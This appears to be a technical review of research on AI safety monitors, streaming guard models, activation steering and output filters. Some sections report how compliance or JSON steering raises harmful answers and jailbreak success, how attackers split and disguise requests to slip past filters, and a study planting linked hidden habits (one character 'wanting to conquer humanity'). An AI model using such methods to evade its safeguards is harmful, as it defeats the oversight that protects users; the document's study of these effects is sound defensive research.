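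*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an intermediate unit, the sentence. The system holds each sentence in a buffer until a guard model has checked the reply up to that point, while the chatbot writes the next sentence. Across five benchmarks, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. The "sentences" are short because the software also splits text at commas.

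Checking in parallel hides most of the delay. Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of sentences, D the time for one check, and v the chatbot's speed in tokens per second. The extra time to complete a reply is

(M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D.

The first term is the time spent waiting when a check takes longer than writing the next sentence. The second is the time taken by the final check, which runs after all the writing is finished.

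Yu and colleagues' average reply had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 80 tokens per second, a 10-token sentence takes 125 milliseconds to write. Each check finishes before the next sentence does, so only the last check adds delay, for a total of 36 milliseconds. Pausing the chatbot for every check would add 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, a sentence takes only 31.25 milliseconds, so each of the first 15 checks adds a wait of 4.75 milliseconds. With the 36 milliseconds for the last check, the total is 107.25. Yu and colleagues report 102.5, which corresponds to 14 waits instead of 15. These figures are estimates from replayed replies and assume that every sentence and check takes the average time.

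The formula covers only when the reply ends. At 80 tokens per second, the first words appear after 161 milliseconds instead of 12.5, because the user has to wait for a whole sentence to be generated and checked. This wait is still too short to bother most people.

The buffer removes the delay only for harm that is recognizable by the end of the sentence. The first steps of a dangerous recipe may look like cooking, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can withdraw text released before an alarm. For the unsafe replies that the guard caught, the first alarm came on average at sentence 1.72, after the user had seen less than one sentence. A longer buffer would catch more of the harm that takes longer to recognize, but a buffer as long as the reply would turn the system back into an ordinary output filter.

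### What prediction adds

A monitor can also act earlier by estimating where a reply is heading, although this doesn't change the theoretical limit.

*Predict, Don't React* compares this approach with a monitor trained to find the point where text first becomes harmful. The forecasting monitor was trained to predict the average harm of 16 continuations sampled from four models. The researchers tested both monitors on 813 unsafe replies and counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the passage marked as harmful, usually one sentence. The forecasting monitor was on time for 92.6% of replies and missed 4.9%, while the other was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Their false alarm rates on harmless replies with alarming vocabulary were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%, so the forecasting monitor's advantage did not come from raising more alarms.

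A decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the monitor. Even the slowest monitor took slightly less time than an 8-billion-parameter chatbot takes to write one token, so in principle the system can stop before another token appears.

Forecasting still leaves a trade-off between acting early and avoiding false alarms. The researchers also trained monitors to predict the harm of the worst or best sampled continuation instead of the average.

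| Training target | On time (%) | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst continuation | 95.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Average | 92.6 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Best continuation | 82.5 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Prediction can also help after an alarm. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that stops a reply about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". In the paper's system, an alarm triggers a second model, which outlines how the reply will probably continue and uses that outline to judge whether the reply is safe. The system blocks the reply only if the second model also judges it unsafe. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, wrongful refusals on four benchmarks fell from 28.4% to 7.2% on average, and successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%.

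When Wang and colleagues removed the second judgment, wrongful refusals returned to 28.7% but successful attacks stayed low, at 12.0%. The drop in attacks therefore came from extra training of the first monitor. Prediction by itself corrected false alarms and may have let through slightly more harm, as one would expect when text gets a second chance to be judged safe. The chatbot keeps writing while the second model runs, so a developer who wants to prevent exposure during that time still needs a buffer.

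### Feedback with the wrong sign

Agents contain feedback loops even without a safeguard. When a tool call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to the text the model reads before acting again. The error message is supposed to make the agent try something else.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The study defines the corrective gain of a failure record as

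G = log P(same call, before the failure) − log P(same call, after the failure).

A positive G means that the record of a failed call discourages repeating it, and a negative G means that the record encourages repeating it. G was negative for every model, at about −1.03 per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. In Gumaan's comparison of the failed call with three alternatives, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

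To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment of the call. Most of the effect remained, and the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, because language models tend to copy strings they have just read. Rewording the error message changed almost nothing, but quoting the call in it made repetition more likely. The correct call usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one, so copying also raised the correct call's probability, but by much less.

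Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks under several arrangements.

| What happens after a failure | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the call and the error | 31 | 42 |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 58 |
| The agent sees a description of the failure without the call | 16 | 33 |
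| The software deletes the attempt | 80 | 33 |
| The agent sees the call and the error, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8 | 42 |

Deleting the failed call led to the most repetition, because the model always chose its most likely next token and so produced the same call from the same text. Safeguards that delete a flagged passage and ask for another therefore need some randomness or a corrective influence to get a different result. The chatbot in *CARE* has a corrective influence. Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition the most but did not help the agent solve more tasks. In one run, the model kept the failed call and added pieces of the error message to it.

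Engineers call a loop like this positive feedback. In a linear version with two steps, the loop might add half of the first error to the second instead of subtracting it. A persistent disturbance (1, 1) then becomes (1, 1.5), and an alternating one (1, −1) becomes (1, −0.5). The loop amplifies the slow errors that feedback is supposed to suppress. Stronger feedback amplifies them more, and in Gumaan's tests a second and third failure of the same call each made another repeat more likely. No theorem makes this fault unavoidable, and a designer can correct the sign, for example by describing the failure without quoting the call.

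The result may not hold for the large models behind commercial agents. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A fitted line reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but omitting one model at a time moved that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Feedback helped the agents in *ToolSafe*, so the sign of the correction probably differs between systems, and developers would need to measure it.

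A stable loop can also settle on a wrong answer. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) tested three open-weight models and found that their confident wrong answers were not systematically more sensitive to small changes in the models' activations than their confident correct ones. Asking the models to check whether they had grounds for an answer reduced confident errors, but they also answered fewer questions. Like blocking, this check gives up some useful output to avoid bad output.

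### A test for a waterbed effect

The direct test for a waterbed effect is to measure how a loop responds to disturbances of different speeds, with the safeguard on and off.

For activation steering, researchers could add a small push along the steered direction, vary its strength as a sine wave over the tokens of a reply, and measure how far the steered feature moves with the wave. The amplitude of that movement with the safeguard on, divided by its amplitude with the safeguard off, is |S| at the wave's frequency.

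The analysis in *Right Token, Right Time* gives a concrete prediction for its controller, CLABS. Take the earlier example, in which 80% of the feature's value carries over to the next token and the proportional term reduces this to 50%. Without the integral term,

S = (z − 0.8)/(z − 0.5).

| Tokens per cycle of the disturbance | Predicted ratio, on to off |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
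| 4 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.20 |

The average of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero. If the measured ratios followed this pattern, the loop would have a mild waterbed effect. Ratios below 1 at every frequency would suggest that the correction acts within the same step or that the linear model is wrong. Ratios above 1 for slow disturbances would suggest that the correction has the wrong sign.

*MathBode* (Wang, 2025) uses sine waves to test language models, though not safeguards. The benchmark takes a mathematics problem and varies one number in it in a sine wave across 64 versions, completing between 1 and 16 cycles. It compares the amplitude and timing of the model's answers with those of the exact solutions. For some types of problem, most models' answers followed fast variations less fully than slow ones and lagged further behind. But each version seems to be a separate prompt. If so, the model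 has no memory of the previous version, and the results show how its errors depend on the number, not how it responds over time. A test of a safeguard would have to put the whole wave into one continuing reply.

Wang checks whether models are linear by measuring how much of the response appears at twice the frequency of the input. A test of steering would need the same check, since CLABS's steering strength can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. Repeating the test with larger and smaller waves would show where the linear prediction stops working.

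Comparing results with the safeguard on and off may not isolate the effect of feedback, because turning CLABS off also removes the average push. Jones's results suggest that this push alone can change how the model responds to errors. A third condition, with random steering of the same share of tokens, would separate the two effects.

Random token choices add noise, but the amount of data needed is modest. Suppose the wave moves the feature by a tenth of its normal token-to-token variation, and researchers want to measure that amplitude to within about 10%. If the noise is independent from token to token, they need about 20,000 tokens for each frequency and condition, or 100 replies of 200 tokens. Testing five frequencies under three conditions would take about 300,000 tokens, which a small model can generate in a few hours on one graphics card.

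## Whether steering one behaviour worsens others

The waterbed effect applies only to what a feedback loop controls, but most complaints about activation steering concern its side effects on other behaviours. For example, steering a model to be concise can make it seem less expert, and steering it to comply can make it answer requests it should refuse. A better method might remove these side effects if they arise because the model represents different behaviours in overlapping ways, but if their total is fixed, it can only shift them from one behaviour to another.

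### What each explanation predicts

If steering conserves some total across behaviours, every improvement in one requires a loss in others. All effective ways of steering a behaviour should then do about the same total harm to the others, and removing one side effect should make others worse. Gentler steering shouldn't help much either, because in a waterbed effect the harm and the benefit shrink together. For example, if a two-step loop subtracts 10% of the first error at the second step, one pattern of disturbance shrinks by 4.9% and another grows by 5.1%. Halving the correction to 5% roughly halves both figures.

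According to the overlap explanation, steering one behaviour affects another when the model represents them along overlapping directions. Suppose the directions for behaviours A and B have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. Pushing the activations by 1 along A then also moves them by 0.5 along B. If this explanation is right, side effects can be welcome or unwelcome, behaviours with perpendicular directions should not affect each other, and steering A should change B exactly as much as steering B changes A.

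Subtracting the steering vector's component along B's direction should also remove the side effect. In the example, the remaining vector moves A by only 0.75, so it must be scaled up by a third to have the full effect, which makes it 15% longer than the original vector. For a cosine of c, the new vector must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the original. Two behaviours with nearly the same direction are therefore very hard to separate.

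### A matrix of side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes many others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its 67 behaviours include giving minimal answers, using analogies, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests.

For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added it at every token in one middle layer. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 behaviours on each Gemma model and for 47 on Qwen. They counted the remaining behaviours only as possible side effects.

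The researchers then found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and chose five strengths within it. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times each. The prompts included coding tasks, angry customer messages and borderline-harmful requests. This produced about 128,000 replies per model, and a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply from 1 to 4 on the behaviours. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. They calculated the side effect, in points, by multiplying the average slope by the width of the range.

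They counted a side effect as significant if the slopes differed clearly from zero across prompts, after a correction for testing thousands of pairs.

| Model | Pairs tested | Significant side effects | Median size (points) | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3,432 | 1,124 (33%) | 0.20 | 39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,432 | 1,676 (49%) | 0.25 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,102 | 1,562 (50%) | 0.25 | 53 |

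Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. The largest side effect on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, which occurred when steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it volunteer more unrequested suggestions. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. The side effects therefore depend on the steering direction and do not result from just any disturbance to the model.

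About 64% of the variation in the matrix follows a single pattern, in which initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase while terse answers become rarer, or the reverse. About five independent patterns account for most of the matrix, compared with 23 to 26 in shuffled versions. But roughly half of the significant side effects hardly change when the researchers remove the main pattern.

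In 18–26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affects the other, the two effects have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

This rules out the simplest version of the overlap explanation, in which one direction both produces a behaviour and reveals it, but overlap could still occur in other ways because the two directions may differ. Suppose pushing along (1, 0) steers A and pushing along (0, 1) steers B, while the model's later layers express A according to the activation's dot product with (1, −0.5) and B according to its dot product with (0.5, 1). Steering A by one unit then raises B by 0.5, while steering B by one unit lowers A by 0.5. These side effects occur even though the steering vectors are perpendicular and their cosine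 therefore predicts none.

### Whether anything in the matrix is conserved

Ong and colleagues do not test for a conserved total, but their results give little reason to expect one. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. Summing the effects would not reveal a fixed total either, because the sum depends on which behaviours the researchers listed and how they worded them. If they had scored "long answers" instead of "minimal answers", the sign of that effect would change, and adding another coding habit would also change the sum. Bode's integral doesn't have this problem, because frequencies have a natural scale.

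The main pattern seems to be that steering towards longer replies weakens behaviours typical of short ones, and vice versa. This seems to be a real feature of how these models respond to steering, rather than only a result of some behaviours being contradictory by definition, as when a reply can't be both minimal and full of extras. The researchers identified pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary text, and these pairs made up 12–17% of the significant side effects, about the same as their share of all pairs. Whether longer replies are a drawback depends on what the user wants, and nothing in the data suggests that the gains and losses must balance.

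The theorems on feedback don't require a balance here either, since adding a constant vector is open-loop control.

A more direct test would compare the total side effects of several methods that produce the same change in a behaviour. Existing results cover only a few side effects at a time, but these do differ between methods. In the toxicity tests of PID steering, Activation Addition raised perplexity more than PID steering on one model and removed far less toxicity. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that trains each new steering vector on activations already altered by the earlier ones. This method produced stronger personality traits than ordinary steering at every level of perplexity, so the loss of fluency for a given trait strength depended on the method.

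### Forecasting the side effects

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They trained a probe, r(j), to recognize each behaviour j from activations in ordinary text, four or five layers after the steering layer. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the steering layer. If v(i) is the steering vector for behaviour i, the forecast is the inner product

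⟨Wv(i), r(j)⟩.

This refines the overlap explanation by comparing what the steering push becomes after several layers with the direction that reveals the other behaviour. It can therefore predict asymmetric effects, where steering one behaviour affects a second more than steering the second affects the first.

The researchers compared the forecast ranking of side effects with the measured ranking, on behaviours that the forecaster had not seen and that the probes could recognize. The rank correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39 for the forecasts, and between 0.14 and 0.28 for the cosine between steering vectors. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.79 and 0.91, rather than 1.

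On the three models, the new method predicted the correct sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. The plain cosine was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The new method's main advantages are that it ranks side effects better overall and covers behaviours that nobody can steer.

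The forecasts were worse at predicting the size of a side effect. Size depended more on the affected behaviour, which alone explained 34–49% of the variation, than on the steered behaviour, which explained 5–15%. Some behaviours seem to change easily no matter which behaviour researchers steer.

Most of the forecasting error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the true activations, the rank correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.45. When they instead fitted new readout directions to the measured side effects of other steering vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Linear overlap between a steering vector and a suitable readout direction therefore accounts for much of the ranking, but that direction is hard to find from ordinary text. All of these results depend on the judge model. One human rater checked 15 behaviours and agreed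 closely with the judge on only four.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

How much a side effect matters also depends on how it grows with the strength of steering. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived bounds for both the gain and the loss. Let B be the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so that B lies between −1 and 1. At steering strength r,

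B(r) ≥ tanh(ar + arctanh B(0)),

where a measures how well the push separates aligned answers from misaligned ones in the model's last layer. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1, so the gain is linear at first.

The loss concerns P, the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. If P₀ is this probability without steering, then with high probability

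P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)k(1 + c²r²/2)].

Here c measures how much steering disturbs the scores of the possible answers, and k, which is at most 1, reflects how loose the bound is. For small r, the loss is proportional to r².

The loss is quadratic because the theorem assumes that steering changes the scores of unrelated answers at random. Suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers, and steering raises one's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5, relative to the right answer. A model's probabilities depend on the exponentials of its scores, so the weights of the wrong answers change from 1 and 1 to 1.65 and 0.61. The total rises by 13%. If the changes are half as large, the total rises by 3%.

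These formulas can be used to find the best strength. Suppose a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to experiments on two versions of Llama 2 13B. Suppose also that both bounds are exact, with k = 1, and that the unsteered model gives aligned answers half the time and answers 60% of unrelated questions correctly. The share of aligned answers is then (1 + tanh(0.5r))/2, and the share of correct answers is 0.6/(1 + 0.05r²).

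| Strength r | Aligned (%) | Correct (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 1 | 73 | 57 | 130 |
| 2 | 88 | 50 | 138 |
| 3 | 95 | 41 | 137 |
| 4 | 98 | 33 | 132 |
| 8 | 100 | 14 | 114 |

If aligned and correct answers count equally, the best steering strength r is about 2.25, which gives 90% aligned and 48% correct answers. The best strength is lower for a developer who cares more about correct answers. For small r, steering raises the share of aligned answers by about 0.25r and lowers the share of correct answers by about 0.03r². If a lost correct answer counts w times as much as a gained aligned one, the net benefit is 0.25r − 0.03wr², which is highest at r = 0.25/(0.06w). For w = 4, this approximation gives r = 1.04. The full curves give r = 0.92, where 72% of answers are aligned and 58% are correct.

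In the experiments, as steering strength increased, behaviour changed along roughly the predicted S-shaped curve, and accuracy on exam questions and programming tasks fell roughly along a parabola. At a strength of 2.5, the steered behaviours had changed substantially, while accuracy had fallen only moderately.

This trade-off differs from a conserved loss in two ways. First, halving a weak push halves the benefit but cuts the loss to a quarter, so gentler steering causes less loss per unit of benefit. Second, the loss depends on c. If a push did not change the scores of unrelated answers, c would be zero and the formula would predict no loss.

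Later measurements suggest that the reassuring half of this theory does not always hold. Its assumption that changes are random may be reasonable for exam questions, but steering often moves related behaviours in a consistent direction. Ong and colleagues found that most of the side effects they measured were nearly linear in steering strength. For such behaviours, halving the strength roughly halves both the side effect and the benefit.

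### Steering that weakens refusals

Loss of refusals is the side effect with the clearest safety consequences. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering done for ordinary commercial reasons. They used only harmless instructions to build two vectors, one to make models more compliant and one to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both vectors worked as intended on all three models they tested. On Gemma-7B, for example, compliance steering reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%.

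The steered models also answered more harmful requests. On 400 such requests, compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B. Steering also helped attackers who had no access to the vectors. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. Two other attacks succeeded more often too, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, and JSON steering added only two or three successes for each.

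The compliance result is unsurprising, because Xiong and colleagues made that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies and reversing the refusal direction, so it reduces refusals of every kind. The JSON result is more surprising, since a data format has nothing to do with safety. The researchers found that steering changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens, where a model usually begins either a refusal or an answer. A reply that opens as structured data doesn't have the usual opening of a refusal. They also report that steering moved the activations of many harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones, but they measured this in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances.

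Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap explanation directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple attacks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering towards some traits made the models safer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering always reduces safety.

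The researchers then computed the cosine between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful. In the attack setting with the clearest effect, this cosine explained 85–91% of the variation between vectors on five of the models, but only 2% on the smallest. The same overlap had a larger effect on larger models. A cosine 0.1 lower added about 13 percentage points to the attack success rate per unit of steering strength on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about 19 on the 32-billion-parameter one.

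Subtracting the refusal component from the steering vectors reduced these shifts by only 11–25% on average, whereas it should have removed most of them if that component were the cause. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the cosine explained 91% of the variation, the average shift in that setting fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The cosine therefore predicts the shifts better than it explains them. Li and colleagues suggest that models may represent refusal along several directions, of which they removed only one, and that later layers may rebuild the subtracted component.

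Ong and colleagues found no useful relation of this kind. On all three models, the correlation between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusals was slightly negative, and their data rule out a positive correlation above about 0.2. Li and colleagues counted successful attacks, using a small set of personality-like traits, whereas Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused, mostly on ordinary prompts, using about 50 vectors per model. The cosine may be predictive for some traits and attacks, but a low value doesn't show that a steering vector is safe.

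### Removing the overlap

Directions for steering different personality traits often overlap, so changing one trait can change another. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector that raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points also raised its carelessness score by 15.4. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.68 between the directions for extraversion and openness. Making all the trait directions perpendicular reduced their dependence on each other but substantially weakened steering. Much of that weakening follows from geometry alone, because at a cosine of 0.68, a vector with the overlap removed keeps only 54% of its original effect unless the researcher increases its strength.

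The amount of overlap also depends on which layer researchers steer. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the relative sizes of trait vectors vary considerably between layers, so a trait that dominates the combined vector at one layer may not dominate at another. At layer 14 of one model, the directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding the two vectors partly cancelled both.

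Reports disagree on whether making steering vectors perpendicular stops them from interfering with each other. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), it keeps correlated traits from pushing each other too far or not far enough, and the order in which researchers apply them no longer matters. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of personality traits by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim that found some interference remained.

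Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created a side effect so they could study its cause. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. Training alone did not make the model show either habit. But when the researchers steered it towards the rubber-duck style, it began advising users to let friendships go. The same steering did not have this effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

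The researchers then subtracted the second habit's direction from the steering vector. The table gives the second habit's highest rate across all the layers and strengths they tried.

| Character | Steered habit | Second habit | Original vector (%) | Overlap removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60 | 70 |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90 | 80 |
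| Ducky | Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70 | 60 |

Removing the overlap made almost no difference. The rates are rough, apparently based on ten questions each, but they are far from zero. The two habits seem to be connected in the model's later computation, so the first can bring out the second even if the steering contains nothing of the second. Prompting the model to adopt the first habit also brought out the second, in 45–56% of replies, so the connection isn't limited to steering.

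These results are evidence against both purely linear overlap and a conserved cost. The researchers created the connection between the two habits with documents, and could remove it by first training the model not to show the second habit. Later training on the first habit then no longer brought out the second. Developers would need to know about the connection in advance to do this, and they usually don't.

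If later layers can rebuild what researchers subtract, it makes sense to measure side effects after those layers. *OPIUM* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a steering vector to make activations at a later layer match those produced by the original vector on one set of prompts and those of the unsteered model on another. Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of including harmful prompts in the data used to build the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, this made the steered model more resistant to attacks than ordinary compliance steering did and preserved its usefulness on harmless requests.

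Conditional steering applies an unmodified vector only to prompts that meet some condition. Xiong and colleagues built their compliance vector using the procedure from one such method, but they applied it to every prompt, so their results show the side effects of unconditional steering. If a classifier recognized 90% of harmful requests and switched the vector off for them, the rate of harmful answers on Llama-3-8B would fall from 38.5% to about 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 38.5%, or 5.7%. This assumes that the requests the classifier misses are no more likely than the rest to get harmful answers, and an attacker would look for requests that violate this assumption. Conditional steering can't help when the wanted and unwanted changes occur in the same reply.

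### Suppressing one form of sycophancy

Instructions in a prompt can have side effects too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) points to the risk that a model that learns not to give in to unsupported objections will also stop changing its mind when a user offers good evidence.

Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, tested whether prompts can correct particular kinds of sycophancy. In their benchmark, a model chooses between a well-reasoned answer and a flattering or evasive one. They sorted each model's mistakes into four types: favouring emotional comfort, hedging, politeness or polished style over sound reasoning. They then wrote each model an instruction targeting its most common mistakes and repeated the 75-question test.

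Llama 3.1 8B mostly favoured emotional comfort, so its instruction was to penalize answers that substitute comfort for analysis. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, or from 66 correct choices to 59. The instruction failed to suppress the targeted kind of sycophancy, which rose from 62.5% to 68.75% of the mistakes, or from about 5 mistakes to 11. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence that suppressing one kind of sycophancy produces others. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell further, from 93.3% to 61.3%, and its targeted mistake, hedging, became more frequent along with the others. Mixtral 8×7B improved by one question.

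With activation steering, one type of mistake may have partly replaced others. Pandey and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards well-reasoned choices and tested it on 45 other questions. Total mistakes fell from 15 to 11, but hedging mistakes rose from 4 to 7, or from 27% of the total to 64%. Mistakes of the other three types fell from 11 to 4, and the share involving emotional comfort fell from 47% to 18%. With so few questions, the increase in hedging could be due to chance, and even if it was real, it offset less than half of the drop in the other types.

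## Whether filters must trade missed harm for wrongful refusals

Steering changes what a model writes, whereas a filter only passes or blocks it. A filter can therefore fail in two ways, by missing harm or by refusing something harmless. Making a filter stricter reduces missed harm but increases wrongful refusals. A better filter might reduce both errors at once, though whether anything limits that improvement is less clear.

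### Detection curves

Most monitors output a score, and the filter blocks every input that scores above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs blocked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs blocked. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but never reduce them, because the filter still blocks everything it blocked before. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that guesses at random produces a diagonal line, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner, with full detection and no false alarms.

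Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful inputs follow the same curve shifted upwards. The table compares a shift of 2 with a shift of 4, and gives the threshold as its distance above the average harmless score.

| Threshold | False alarms (%) | Detection with a shift of 2 (%) | Detection with a shift of 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
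| 1 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 97.7 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 15.9 | 84.1 |

Raising the threshold moves the filter along its curve, with fewer false alarms and more missed harm. Increasing the shift requires a better monitor, but it moves the curve itself, so the filter detects more harm at the same false-alarm rate.

### The total variation bound

The overlap between harmful and harmless inputs limits how far the curve can move. Let P₁ be the distribution of harmful inputs as the monitor sees them, and P₀ that of harmless ones. The total variation distance TV(P₁, P₀) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A filter blocks some set of inputs, its detection rate is the probability of that set under P₁, and its false-alarm rate is the probability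 under P₀. It follows that

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀).

Suppose a monitor labels harmless inputs "low" 90% of the time, "medium" 9% and "high" 1%, and labels harmful inputs "low" 10% of the time, "medium" 30% and "high" 60%. Blocking only "high" inputs stops 60% of harmful inputs and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones, a difference of 59 percentage points. Blocking "medium" inputs as well stops 90% and wrongly refuses 10%, a difference of 80 points, and no other rule based on these labels does better.

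*The Oversight Gap* (2026), which concerns monitors for data leaks between users of a shared system, gives the same bound for balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that pass. Balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2, or 90% in the example. A filter reaches this limit by blocking every input that is more probable under P₁ than under P₀. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains that the total variation distance is also the height at which a line of slope 1 that touches the best possible ROC curve from above meets the vertical axis.

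The distance depends on what the monitor sees. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that a monitor usually receives only a representation of what happened, such as selected variables or counters. If harmful and harmless cases look identical in that representation, the distance is zero. Giving the monitor more information can increase the distance but never reduce it, because a filter can ignore what it doesn't need.

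At the low false-alarm rates that companies need, the bound is often higher than the detection rate that even the best filter can achieve. In the bell-curve example, a shift of 2 gives a distance of 0.683, so the bound on detection is about 68% at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, but the best filter detects about 10%. With a shift of 4, the best filter detects 76% at the same false-alarm rate.

The bound is more restrictive when the distributions nearly coincide. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the example of a university that wants no student to face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation. If the distance between the AI's writing and that of the most similar student is 0.05, the university's detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. A safety filter would face the same problem if its owner promised every group of users a low false-alarm rate, because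 toxicologists ask questions that resemble those of poisoners.

Attackers can also reduce the distance by making harmful requests look ordinary, but this can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Other disguises might reduce accuracy less. The theorem by Ball and colleagues on prompt filters implies that a fast filter may also lack the computing power to reach the bound.

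### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The filter blocks 95 of the harmful ones and about 500 of the harmless ones, so only 95 of its roughly 595 blocks, or 16%, are correct.

Better detection would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct. Perfect detection would add five correct blocks, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would remove 250 wrongful ones and raise the share to 28%. The share also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

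A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. This one wrongly refuses only 1 in 2,000 harmless requests, but that amounts to about five wrongful refusals for every harmful request it stops. That ratio may be acceptable for preventing nerve-agent instructions and too high for preventing rude jokes.

### The "no free lunch" hypothesis

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that any attempt to minimize residual risk, the probability that a guardrail accepts harmful content, necessarily makes the system's answers less useful or the system harder to use, through more false alarms or longer delays. They expect this especially when inputs are ambiguous or attackers are trying to get past the guardrail.

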